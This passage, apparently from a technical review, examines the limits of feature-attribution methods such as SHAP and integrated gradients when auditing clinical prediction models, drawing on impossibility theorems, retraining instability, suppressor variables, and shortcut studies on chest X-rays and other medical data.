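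The proof treats the auditor's problem as a hypothesis test. The auditor wants to decide between two behaviours, for example whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases, and has only the attribution to go on. Call "rises" the default. The true-negative rate is the chance of keeping the default when it is correct, and the true-positive rate is the chance of rejecting it when the output really falls. Both rates refer to the worst case over all models with the behaviour in question. For any rule the auditor might use, the theorem states that

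true-negative rate ≤ 1 − true-positive rate

Tossing a coin reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each rate. The limit holds for the same reason as in the example. For any local behaviour and any score, Bilodeau and colleagues can construct a model that has both. Two models with opposite behaviour can therefore share a score, and a rule that depends only on the score must give the same answer for both. For the same reason, a score of zero doesn't show that the model ignores the feature.

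Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy completeness and linearity, but this theorem shows that satisfying them does not make the scores informative about how the model behaves near the input. Sarpong and Commey cite it as proof that no method can meet every reasonable requirement at once, which is not quite what it states.

### Do trained networks behave this badly?

A worst-case result doesn't rule out that ordinary training rarely produces models like g. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two replies. They first consider a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. At x = 1, with a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution contradicts the sign of the slope for between 25% and 50% of these models.

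They also replied with an experiment in which they trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image collections. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and checked whether the attributions predicted which direction raised the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close to guessing on images.

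The tabular results are more relevant to clinical records than the image results. The image experiment scored individual pixels, but people usually read saliency maps by region, so the experiment may make the maps look less informative than they are in practice.

Several conclusions still hold despite the theorem. If the model is linear, all of these methods recover its behaviour, because the slope is the same everywhere. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for small enough changes, the plain gradient can distinguish a sensitive feature from an insensitive one without error. Sushil and colleagues ranked features by gradient, so the theorem doesn't rule out their ranking, but one more mention of "dnr" in a short note may not be a small change. Integrated gradients and SHAP scores still correctly divide the difference between a prediction and its baseline among the features, but it is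 a mistake to read them as forecasts of what the model would do if a feature changed.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model. To test whether the output depends on a feature, the auditor tries many values of that feature and checks whether the output ever moves by more than a chosen amount. This works if the auditor can assume a limit on how steeply the output changes. In their example, ten pixels might contain a watermark, and the auditor wants to know whether changing them by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. With about 20,000 queries, the auditor can detect such a dependence more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

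The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features the auditor varies together, so nobody could search all combinations of 71,001 words. But testing a specific suspicion, such as one about "dnr", takes only a handful of queries, because a word count has few realistic values.

The reporting checklist that Sarpong and Commey proposed in 2026 covers part of this work. It includes the baseline and other assumptions, the result of at least one randomisation test, at least one measure of faithfulness, and at least one measure of stability, such as how much the scores change when the input changes slightly. It also includes known failures that could affect the results. The checklist is not an agreed standard, and none of its ten items covers the decision the ranking is supposed to support. An auditor would need to add that as a question they can answer by querying the model, such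 as whether deleting every mention of comfort care lowers a patient's predicted risk by more than five percentage points.

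## Why can a ranking change when a model is retrained?

Suppose a hospital's database stores each patient's blood lactate twice, in a laboratory field and in a ward field, and the two values always match. Lactate tends to rise in severe infections, so it helps to predict death. One training run produces model A, whose risk score is 2 × lab lactate. Another run, with different random starting weights, produces model B, whose score is 2 × ward lactate. Both models give every patient the same score, so they are equally accurate. But in model A the slope is 2 for lab lactate and 0 for ward lactate, and in model B the reverse, so the two models rank the features in opposite order.

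Both rankings are also correct. If the ward stopped filling in its field and the system recorded zeros instead, model A's scores would not change, while model B would give every patient a score of zero. An auditor would want to know which model the hospital is running.

This problem affects a ranking by reconstruction error less. The decoder has to restore both fields, and a code with enough information to restore one can also restore the other, so their errors should be nearly equal after any successful training run.

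Researchers call the models that predict almost equally well the Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime. If L* is the lowest average error that any model of a given type can reach, the set contains every model of that type with

L(model) ≤ L* + ε

where ε is a loss of accuracy small enough to ignore.

The set can contain opposite rankings even if no two features are identical. Suppose the true risk score is x₁ + x₂, where both features have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. A model that computes 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ adds 0.5(1 − ρ) to the mean squared error. This increase is 0.5 when the features are uncorrelated but only 0.01 when their correlation is 0.98, which would be easy to miss in noisy data. The model 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ adds the same error but gives the opposite ranking.

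### Faithful, stable and complete

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can have three desirable properties at once when models disagree in this way. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever the model's attribution for j is larger. It is stable if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce. It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties. (Completeness in integrated gradients is a different property, which concerns whether the scores add up.)

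The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Let f be a model with a larger attribution for feature j than for feature k, and g a model with a larger attribution for k than for j. Because the ranking is complete, it must order j and k, and because it is stable, it must use the same order for both models. But putting j above k is unfaithful to g, and putting k above j is unfaithful to f.

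The result doesn't depend on the type of model or the attribution method, so it covers gradient sensitivity as well as SHAP. The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues limits what we can learn about one model from its scores, whereas this theorem concerns a single ranking for many models. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

The proof assumes that f and g exist, and a symmetry argument supports this assumption. Suppose that swapping columns j and k leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Then, for any model with unequal attributions for the two features, swapping those inputs gives a model with the same expected error and the two attributions reversed. If the training procedure also treats the columns alike, it is equally likely to produce either order.

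Real features are rarely that symmetric. The paper's experiments show that correlation alone does not produce the coin toss, although some of its summaries suggest that it does. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 gradient-boosted models, which add up many small decision trees, on a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features. "Worst perimeter" and "worst area" have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped 48% of the time. "Mean area" and "mean concave points" have a correlation of 0.82, but their order flipped only 2% of the time. In a set of real loans, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order never flipped because age mattered about three times as much.

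The ranking of two features is unstable when they are both highly correlated and similarly important. If the difference between their attributions averages Δ over many retrainings, with a standard deviation of σ, the share of models that reverse the usual order is roughly Φ(−Δ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is about 16% when Δ equals σ and 2% when Δ is twice σ.

How much a ranking changes also depends on the type of model. In gradient boosting, each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. If the first tree uses one of two correlated features, that feature gets most of the credit for the signal they share, because little of that signal is left for later trees to correct. A random forest trains its trees independently, so credit spreads more evenly. In neural networks, the ranking depends partly on the random starting weights. On the breast-cancer data,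 380 of the 435 pairs of features changed order in more than 10% of neural networks, compared with 162 for gradient boosting. Part of the gradient-boosting figure came from testing each model on different patients, and with a fixed test set it fell to 102.

### How many datasets are affected?

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosted models on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10% of the models. Fifty-two datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest.

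A dataset counts toward the survey's 68% if it has even one unstable pair of features, anywhere in the ranking. The paper's introduction says that the "most important feature" changes in 68% of the datasets, but the survey didn't measure that. Datasets with more features also have more chances to count because they have more pairs.

The researchers consider 68% a conservative figure because 20 models are too few to detect every unstable pair. But using too few models can also produce false alarms. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% has about a 1 in 13 chance of flipping in at least 3 of 20 models, and some datasets have hundreds of correlated pairs. I would read the survey as good evidence that instability is common, but I would not treat 68% as a minimum. Six of the nine datasets labeled "healthcare-related" were unstable, though the nine include one about software defects and one about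 how chemicals biodegrade.

### Averaging over 25 models

The proposed remedy, called DASH, gives up completeness. The developer trains M models with different random seeds, computes each feature's global attribution in every model, and averages:

average attribution of feature j = [φⱼ(f₁) + φⱼ(f₂) + … + φⱼ(f_M)] / M

Caraker and colleagues recommend at least 25 models for pairs of features that look unstable. Averaging across models rarely produces an exact tie, because two equally important features will still differ slightly by chance. The report therefore lists two features as tied if the average difference between them is less than 1.96 times its standard error.

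Twenty-five models are not always enough. For "worst perimeter" and "worst area", the flip rate fell from 45% with single models to 30% with averages over 25. It reached zero at 50, but the researchers had only trained 50 models, so every average over 50 was the same average. Their own formula for a flip rate of 5% is

M ≥ 2.71 σ²/Δ²

which gives about 120 models for this pair. That may be affordable for small decision trees, but training a large clinical network 120 times is another matter.

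### One deployed model or a training procedure

Caraker and colleagues give the example of a credit model that uses an applicant's income and debt-to-income ratio. SHAP ranks income first after about half of the retrainings and the ratio first after the others, so a lender that has to give rejected applicants a reason would cite low income or high debt depending on the random seed. When they simulated these two features, the order flipped only 8% of the time, even with a correlation of 0.99. In another simulation, with five correlated kinds of income, 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants would get a different top reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used.

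They conclude that using SHAP on one model to check whether it relies on a stand-in for a protected attribute amounts to a coin toss. This is right if the auditor wants to know what the training procedure tends to produce, for example because a lender retrains every month or a researcher claims that debt predicts default better than income does. A ranking from one model is then a single sample, and the auditor needs the training data and code to produce more rankings.

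If the model that rejected the applicant relies on income, then income is the reason for the rejection, even though another seed would have led to a model that relies on debt. The auditor can confirm this by changing the income in the application and running the model again. Caraker and colleagues accept that a fixed model has a reproducible ranking. For debugging a deployed model, they recommend reporting that model's own scores with a warning about instability.

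Using the average in place of the deployed model's ranking could hide a fault. For models A and B above, the average attribution is 1 for each lactate field, which describes neither model. Suppose the deployed credit model relies heavily on postcode, while the other 24 models rely mostly on income. The average would rank postcode low, and an auditor who had only the average might never test it.

The 2018 study of patient notes published lists from one trained pipeline per task. The lists may describe those pipelines well, but nobody knows whether "vasopressin" would still rank above "pressors" after retraining.

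### Features that cancel noise

Correlated features also cause trouble in a single fixed model, because a feature can rank high without having any relationship to the outcome. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a minimal example. The signal is +1 for patients with a disease and −1 for patients without it. One feature measures the signal plus noise, and the other measures only the noise:

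x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

model output = x₁ − x₂ = signal

The model's predictions are always correct. Its slopes are 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂, so the two features tie when ranked by absolute slope, but x₂ alone doesn't help predict who has the disease. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

The model does depend on x₂. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 and the auditor replaces x₂ with its average of zero, accuracy falls from 100% to about 63%. A deletion test would therefore confirm x₂'s high rank.

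Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe how this could happen in medicine. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model uses age to correct the reading, and age ranks high. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use a simplified formula for a diabetes test:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates at breakfast + 40 (if diabetic) + noise

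Ignoring the noise, a reading of 125 could come from a diabetic patient who skipped breakfast or from a healthy one who ate 100 grams of carbohydrates. For the same reading, a model that has carbohydrates as an input predicts a lower probability of diabetes when the patient ate more of them, so carbohydrates get a negative attribution. Someone who read the ranking as medical evidence might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

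Suppressors, which help a model remove unwanted variation even if they don't predict the label, complicate the search for shortcuts. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a watermark on an image can get a high attribution for this reason. Removing it from the model might only make predictions worse. Similarly, ethnicity may rank high in a clinical model because the model uses it to adjust another measurement. Attribution scores alone don't distinguish these cases from a real shortcut or from discrimination.

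### Should attributions describe the model or the data?

Haufe and colleagues think a useful method should give a feature a nonzero score only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. Gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and the usual forms of SHAP fail this requirement. Haufe and colleagues also question whether a model like x₁ − x₂ "uses" x₂ at all, because if the source of their shared noise rises by 1, x₁ and x₂ both rise by 1 and the output stays the same.

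But if an auditor edits x₂ in the patient's record and leaves x₁ alone, the output changes. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) defends attribution on this basis, as a causal question about the model's inputs. By that standard, a method that scored x₂ at zero would be wrong, because a fault in the equipment that measures x₂ would ruin the predictions.

SHAP users have the same disagreement. Marginal SHAP draws its stand-in values from all patients, while conditional SHAP draws them only from patients who match the known features. For model A, which uses only lab lactate, marginal SHAP gives lab lactate all the credit. Conditional SHAP splits the credit equally between the two fields, and would do the same for model B, because anyone who knows the ward value also knows the lab value. The conditional ranking therefore stays the same after retraining in this example,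 but it doesn't show which field the deployed model uses.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. Marginal values were the better guide for loan applicants who wanted to change the model's prediction. For biologists looking for the genes behind a trait, conditional values found more of the true ones when the model used few features. Marginal SHAP also runs the model on combinations far from the training data, such as a lab lactate of 8 with a ward lactate of 1, a drawback that *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates with two correlated features.

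For an audit of a deployed model, I find the case for describing the model stronger. The auditor then has to treat association with the disease as a separate question and check it in the data, for instance by testing whether x₂ alone differs between patients with and without the disease. This check isn't conclusive either. Martin and Haufe note that features can be informative only in combination. If a disease occurs when exactly one of two genes is active, and each gene is active in half of all patients independently of the other, neither gene alone predicts anything. (The example they print, a product of two 0/1 variables, doesn't show this, since a zero in either variable already settles the answer.)

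Their own method changes SHAP to use a diagram of what causes what, and it correctly gives breakfast a score of zero in the diabetes example. An auditor who has such a diagram for a handful of laboratory values could use the method, but nobody has one for 71,001 words.

### Different methods on the same model

Two methods can disagree about one fixed model, without any retraining. Suppose the noise in the x₁ − x₂ example is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. For a healthy patient with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, the model correctly outputs −1. The table shows the results of five methods for this model. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the patients and measures how much the mean squared error rises. Pattern is the covariance between a feature and the model's output. Both are global scores, so they are the same for every patient.

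| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Ranked first by absolute size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | tie |
| Marginal SHAP | 2 | −3 | x₂ |
| Conditional SHAP | −0.39 | −0.61 | x₂ |
| Permutation importance | 20 | 18 | x₁ |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 | x₁ |

These numbers are all correct, even though marginal SHAP gives x₁ a positive score and conditional SHAP gives it a negative one for the same patient and model. Agreement between methods would also be weak evidence, since four of the five give the suppressor a substantial score.

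Real models show similar disagreement. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Different baselines or stand-in values can cause such conflicts, so an auditor with two conflicting lists should compare those settings before deciding that either is wrong.

Some methods give different rankings when rerun on the same model because they rely on random samples. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran LIME, SHAP and DiCE 50 times on each of 50 cases from four datasets. DiCE looks for changes to the input that would alter the prediction. For each case, they measured how far down the ranking the features' scores stayed clearly separated across runs. With a random forest, SHAP was at least as stable as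 LIME in every diabetes case and in 74% of heart-disease cases. DiCE's scores were sometimes little more stable than random ones. The measure covers only repeatability, so a method that returned the same wrong ranking every time would get a perfect score.

More computation reduces this kind of noise. Caraker and colleagues ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one fixed neural network, each time with a different random sample of 50 patients to supply the stand-in values. Of the 435 pairs of features in the breast-cancer data, 47 were unstable. With samples of 200 patients, that number fell to 18.

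## Have feature rankings found real faults in clinical models?

Attribution maps have helped researchers find real shortcuts in models that read chest X-rays. In the best-documented cases, though, the researchers already suspected a problem and confirmed it by editing images or changing the training data. There is much less evidence that rankings reveal faults nobody suspected.

### Pneumonia and the hospital's metal marker

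Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They tested them on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana. A network trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.815 in Indiana.

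The higher figure was misleading because pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images and 1.2% of the NIH's. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image reaches an AUC of 0.861. The network's AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. It did no worse in Indiana than at either hospital it had trained on. An auditor could have found the inflated score by testing each hospital's images separately, without an explanation method or a third hospital.

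To check that networks exploit differences in pneumonia rates between hospitals, Zech and colleagues drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and the groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in the training data | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
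| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| NIH 9%, Mount Sinai 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| NIH 9.9%, Mount Sinai 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| Mount Sinai 9%, NIH 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the networks scored on data from the hospitals they were trained on, and the worse they scored on data from Indiana. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut, and it doesn't depend on any attribution.

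Attribution had a smaller part in the study. The researchers trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images. They then made activation maps for this network, which show how strongly each region of an image supports its answer. The maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the corner of the image. But in a typical NIH image, about 36 of the 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would not have removed every clue to the hospital. Because the maps explain the hospital network, they show which clues were available but not which ones the pneumonia network used.

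A network could also tell images from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken in its inpatient wards without error. The emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

### COVID-19 detectors and the letters on the image

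In 2020, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative images came from the NIH. Because the two classes came from different sources, any consistent difference between the sources predicts the label.

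DeGrave and colleagues' networks lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. This presumably means half of the performance above chance, since halving the AUC itself would leave a network no better than guessing. Simpler networks lost just as much, and so did networks trained on the Spanish images and tested on the original ones, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region.

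The researchers then made saliency maps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many reference images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted places where radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19: the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows added for publication, the edges of the image, and the diaphragm.

DeGrave and colleagues tested these suspicions by editing images. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. For comparison, they swapped random patches of the same size 1,000 times. Only 4 of those swaps raised the negative image's odds more, and none lowered the positive image's odds as much. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top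 of the image, where they usually appeared in positive X-rays, multiplied the odds by about 700. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the networks can respond to markers and position, but not how often those features decide a diagnosis.

A drop in AUC at another hospital shows only that something fails to transfer, while the maps suggested what it was. The maps also pointed to a shortcut that did transfer, which testing there could not reveal. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a network that relied on position would keep some of its accuracy in Spain. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that a good result at a new hospital isn't enough to rule out shortcuts.

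Checking what a model relies on matters more now that some newer models perform nearly as well on external data as on internal data, because a small drop in performance doesn't reveal which features the model uses. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies from 2022 to 2025, includes a model that distinguishes COVID-19 from influenza on CT scans, with an AUC of 0.91 internally and 0.90 externally. A prostate-cancer system had AUCs of 0.95 and 0.91.

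However, DeGrave and colleagues overstate what their maps can guarantee when they say that methods such as integrated gradients provably give importance to important pixels and none to unimportant ones. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that a score of zero does not prove that a network ignores a feature. DeGrave's team also knew of Zech's work on X-ray markers, and the markers were visible in simple averages of the images from each source.

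### Shortcuts that the user doesn't suspect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people detect a spurious correlation they don't already suspect. They pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, then trained networks to sort X-rays by bone age. Other versions used stripes or a blurred background instead of the tag. They repeated the experiments with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

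The test for whether a network used a shortcut was to add the shortcut to images that the network had placed in other classes. A network counted as reliant if more than 85% of the images switched to the class associated with the shortcut, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every shortcut and class.

They then scored each attribution map by its visual similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The score is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones.

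| Method and network | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, network relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Gradient, network ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients, network relies on the tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Integrated gradients, network ignores the tag | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost as much when the network did not rely on it as when it did. For dogs, the gradient map matched the tag slightly better in the network that did not rely on it. A bright hospital tag on a map gives an auditor a reason to cover the tag and run the model again, but the map alone does not show that the model relies on the tag.

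Feature rankings can raise similar false alarms about text models. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, ranked words for a model that detects dementia from speech transcripts. Many top-ranked words came from the speaking task or the transcribers' conventions, which looks like a shortcut. But deleting the top-ranked words had either a weak effect or the opposite of the expected one.

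Someone who doesn't suspect the tag may inspect only images without it. On ordinary hand X-rays, the gradient maps from networks that relied on the tag and from normal networks had a similarity of 0.37. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert the user. This score alone doesn't establish that, because 0.37 is weak similarity by their own rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But two normal networks might differ as much after retraining, and an auditor with one network has no normal version to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations show signs of an unknown shortcut, and its subtitle suggests, more hopefully, that some may.

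Every word in a word-count model's vocabulary has its own slope, so "morgue" can rank high even for a patient whose notes never mention it. Pixel maps lack this advantage because no single pixel stands for "hospital tag". The results of Adebayo and colleagues, who caution that they tested only images, may therefore be too pessimistic for word-count models.

All the attribution methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it. The blur covered a known area but wasn't a visible object like the tag. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* avoids this problem by searching the data instead of the model. It trains networks to each detect one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness, and checks whether they can separate COVID-19 images from the rest. It reports sharpness and contrast shortcuts in one public collection,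 COVIDx, and none in three collections curated by medical professionals. This method can catch invisible differences, but only the kinds its designers thought of, and it doesn't show whether a given model uses them.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or only the predictions. Among people who had not been warned about shortcuts, the median rating for a classifier that relied on one was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad. A normal classifier got 4 in both cases. The maps seem to have made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the faulty model. Warning people about possible shortcuts did not lower the SmoothGrad median.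 The only group to reject a shortcut-reliant classifier, with a median of 2, had received both the warning and explanations from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on concepts the user names in advance.

### Six methods on hospital records

A method that misses unknown shortcuts can still be useful if it correctly ranks what a model responds to. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, using MIMIC-IV, the successor to the database used in the 2018 study of patient notes. Their models used diagnostic codes and laboratory results over time to predict death, length of stay, or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For each of these three tasks, they trained StageNet (a recurrent network), a transformer, and a hybrid of StageNet with attention, for a total of nine models.

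They ran six attribution methods on about 1,000 patient samples per task and scored each method by deletion, multiplying its comprehensiveness by one minus its sufficiency. Two of the methods are new here. Chefer combines attention weights with gradients, so it works only on the six models that have attention. GIM adjusts the gradient to account for parts of a network that compensate for one another.

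| Method | Models where it beat a random ranking | Models where it beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| SHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Chefer | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| GIM | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

DeepLIFT and LIME each beat random rankings on six models and lost on three, which is weak evidence that either method is better than chance. If each comparison were a coin toss, a method would win at least six of nine about a quarter of the time, but it would win all nine only once in 512. These odds are rough because the models share data and tasks.

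Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining all 137,778 samples in the mortality dataset would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 hours with LIME, and they recommend against both. This is good advice for anyone who needs a ranking over the whole population, but an auditor who can only query the model may have no alternative. At the same speed, SHAP would take about two hours for 1,000 samples. LIME may have scored poorly partly because the researchers gave it only 200 altered copies of each input. More copies might have improved its scores but would have taken longer.

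The benchmark left out the plain gradient, the method used in the 2018 study, so it doesn't show how gradient sensitivity compares with the other methods. It also measured faithfulness but included no search for faults. One of the mortality models had an AUC of 0.96 and used diagnostic codes, which can leak the outcome when they come from the same hospital stay. A faithful ranking might reveal such a leak, but the published results give scores and running times without listing the top-ranked codes.

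### Do the maps agree with doctors?

Other studies compare attribution maps with the places where doctors look. For *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) had two radiologists outline ten kinds of finding on X-rays, then compared those outlines with maps from seven methods and with outlines by a second group of radiologists. GradCAM, generally the best method, overlapped with the first group's outlines 26.6% less on average than the second group did. It was 29.4% worse than the second group when the test was only whether the single most important point fell inside the first group's outline.

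The gap varied a lot. GradCAM's overlap was 76.2% worse than the radiologists' for lung lesions but 56.1% better for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. The network detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, yet the brightest point of the map fell on the device in only 35.7% of the images it classified correctly. GradCAM may have missed the device, or the network may have recognised something else about patients who have one. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

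The more recent study *Beyond Local Inspection* (Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues, 2026) trained four networks on electrocardiograms (ECGs), one for each of four heart conditions, and applied 13 gradient-based methods. Guidelines specify the part of the heartbeat that matters for each diagnosis. The study measured coverage, the share of a method's positive scores that falls in that part. The table gives coverage in per cent for some of the methods.

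| Method | Atrioventricular block | Ischaemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 34.0 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Gradient | 64.0 | 32.8 | 68.1 | 69.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1 | 29.0 | 96.2 | 80.6 |
| Relevance propagation | 50.4 | 4.6 | 97.0 | 93.9 |
| Relevance propagation with SIGN | 71.4 | 63.8 | 87.0 | 75.3 |

In the two bundle branch blocks, the important part is the tall spike in each heartbeat. In ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, the important part is the ST segment, a low stretch after the spike. Methods that multiply by the input, or measure its distance from a baseline, favour tall parts of the signal. Integrated gradients scores had an average correlation of 0.69 with the signal's height. SIGN reduces this effect by multiplying by the input's sign (+1 or −1) instead of the input itself. Nine of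 the 13 methods did worse than random scores on at least one condition.

Relevance propagation would have looked excellent if tested only on a bundle branch block. Gumpfer and colleagues therefore rank methods by their performance on their worst condition instead of their average performance, which makes sense for an auditor who doesn't know in advance where a fault may be.

But coverage measures clinical plausibility. A score of 63.8% for ischaemia means that the map agrees with cardiologists, though the network might still rely on the spike. Gumpfer and colleagues say they did not test faithfulness. They point out that the 4.6% and 63.8% scores came from the same network, so the difference must come from the methods, but this doesn't show which map is closer to what the network computes. Integrated gradients did very well on deletion tests in the MIMIC-IV benchmark and badly here on two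 of four conditions. The two studies used different models and data, and deletion tests measure faithfulness rather than plausibility.

A method that always favoured the ST segment would score well for ischaemia even if the network relied on something else. The auditor can test the network directly by moving the ST segment to its normal level and checking whether the predicted risk of ischaemia falls. This edit is fairly realistic, because doctors diagnose ischaemia from an ST segment that lies above or below that level.

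### Do explanations help clinicians notice a biased model?

Regulators have suggested that explanations might protect patients by letting clinicians see when a model goes wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomised survey. More than 450 clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states took part, according to the news site MDedge. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (HealthDay, 2023). Two descriptions came without AI, to measure the clinicians' own accuracy. Six came with a model's predictions, and a randomly chosen group of clinicians also received image-based explanations.

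Jabbour and colleagues found that diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with an ordinary model and its explanations than without AI. Accuracy was 11.3 points lower with a systematically biased model, and explanations did not significantly reduce the harm. The clinicians judged written cases in a survey, with less information than on a ward and no patient affected by their answers. Still, the trial tested explanations in the situation where they are supposed to help.

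Other trials have mostly measured whether explanations improve accuracy overall. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies at low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps added to the predictions. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant, and it could be due to practice because the surgeons saw the maps last.

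*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit, but all the AI advice in that study was correct. An explanation that only made clinicians more willing to agree would look helpful in such a trial but do harm whenever the model was wrong. A stricter test is to give clinicians a false explanation without telling them. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this for ten cases by shuffling the contributions among the features. If clinicians trust shuffled explanations as much as real ones, they aren't being persuaded by the content of the explanations.

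### The dispute over explanation in health care

In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues made the best-known case against relying on explanations in health care. *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* (Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) summarises their concern that explanations that don't match a model's actual logic can give users and regulators false confidence. The results above support that concern. A map can highlight a tag that the network ignores, and giving clinicians explanations from a biased model did not significantly reduce the effect of its errors on them.

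Since an explanation added afterwards only approximates how a model works, Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can understand directly. Using such models would remove the need to guess at a network's logic, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to assess a network that a hospital already uses.

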